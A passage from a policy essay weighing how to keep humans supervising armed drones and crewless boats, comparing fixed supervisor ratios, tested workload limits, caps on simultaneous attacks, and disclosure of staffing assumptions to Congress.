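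A designer could have the vehicle return to base periodically instead of fitting a kill switch, but Wallach notes that the force might then need more vehicles. If each vehicle spends a quarter of its time on these returns, keeping 100 on the job takes about 133.

Wallach sees compliance as an advantage as well as a burden, and he wants policymakers to recognise that better programming and processing can make a vehicle better at following the law. But the incentive to pay for compliance equipment depends on the price of the vehicle. If the equipment cost $1,000, an invented figure, it would add 0.004 percent to the price of a $25 million CCA and triple the price of a $500 attack drone. Fitting it to all 200,000 small drones in the Pentagon's plan would cost $200 million. The cheapest weapons, which a force uses in the largest numbers, are therefore the most likely to go without it.

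Cutting supervisors could pay for some of this equipment. With 100 crewless boats always at sea, going from one supervisor for every five boats to one for every ten would remove 56 posts. At an assumed $100,000 a year per post, that saves $56 million over ten years, or about $187,000 for each boat in a fleet of 300. A navy could spend the money on better cameras and collision-avoidance software, and might have a safer fleet as a result. No rule requires it to spend the savings this way, and under the Pentagon's minimum-manpower rule the posts would disappear whether or not it did.

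Some of Wallach's features still need people. Someone has to see a reason to press the kill switch, and someone has to examine the recordings. If a buyer purchases the equipment but removes these people, the safeguard is incomplete.

### A fixed minimum ratio

The simplest rule would be a fixed minimum, such as one supervisor for every four armed drones. American civil aviation already has a minimum of one operator per small drone. Since 2016, anyone who wants to operate more than one at a time has needed a waiver, which companies obtain for light shows.

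An inspector can check a ratio by counting. GAO could show that the Air Force fell short of its 10:1 minimum, but nobody could have audited a promise of "appropriate" staffing. A ratio also prevents gradual erosion. Without one, a supervisor's load can grow from four drones to twelve because each added drone seems harmless, even though nobody decided that twelve was safe. Finally, with a ratio in place, planners applying the minimum-manpower rule could no longer treat the required supervisors as surplus.

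The main objection to setting a single number of drones per supervisor is that tasks differ too much. One person might safely supervise ten cargo drones but be overwhelmed by two that are following people through a town. A single number would waste staff on the first job or endanger civilians on the second, and it would give companies less reason to develop automation that reduces the work.

California avoided this problem in hospitals by requiring one nurse for every two patients in intensive care and one for every five on an ordinary ward. An army could likewise set different ratios for cargo, surveillance and attack flights. But a drone can switch from surveillance to attack within a minute, so the army would need extra supervisors on standby to meet the stricter ratio and would be tempted to keep classifying the flight as surveillance.

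A unit could also meet a required ratio with supervisors who do little supervising, such as a clerk who approves everything or an officer with three other jobs. The captain on night duty at Kandahar was present during the Uruzgan operation, so a headcount would have included him. The Russian operators in Kherson had a ratio of 1:1. A minimum ratio would need to specify that supervisors have no other duties, have passed a test on the system they supervise, and can stop an attack without asking permission.

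Even with those conditions, a legislature that chose 1:4 today would be guessing, because it would have no study of how staffing affects civilian deaths. A cautious guess may still be better than no limit.

### Limits based on work instead of heads

A tested workload limit would account for differences between tasks. The buyer would set the maximum number of vehicles at the point where operators start to make too many mistakes, including attacks on civilians, during the busiest ten minutes of a realistic mission. The limit would rise if better software reduced the work, which would give companies a good incentive to improve it.

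The test's weakness is that whoever designs it can influence the result. A contractor will prefer a quiet mission with clearly marked targets, so an independent office should write the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test. Every major software update would also require a new test, which would be expensive for a test office that may be losing most of its budget. The civilian-protection staff that the Pentagon moved to eliminate in 2025 could have helped with the scenarios.

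A cap on simultaneous attacks would be easier to enforce because software can do it. With a cap of one, a person could watch twenty drones, but the system would hold each new attack until the previous one was over. If each attack took five minutes from proposal to impact, the supervisor could oversee at most 12 an hour. Some targets would escape during the wait. That is acceptable in a town but not for a ship under missile attack, so the cap would need an exception for defence against incoming weapons, much like the one in Directive 3000.09.

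The cap protects the supervisor's attention only after someone has proposed an attack. It would not help a supervisor who was watching twenty videos an hour earlier and missed the children entering a house. A force would still need screeners, or a separate limit on how many videos one person watches.

Publishing the staffing assumptions with the budget would cost the least. American law already requires manpower estimates for large programmes. The Pentagon could add the planned number of vehicles per operator, the time allowed for each decision, the number of screeners, and the test results behind these figures. Congress could then compare the plan with what units do, as GAO did for the Marine Corps' Blackjack.

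The Pentagon could fairly object that an enemy who knows the ratio of vehicles to supervisors also knows how many incidents to stage at once. It could give Congress the exact figures in a classified annex and publish only whether each system passed its workload test. These disclosures should cover cheap drones even when the purchase is too small to require a full estimate, because one supervisor is likely to oversee more of them than of any other weapon.
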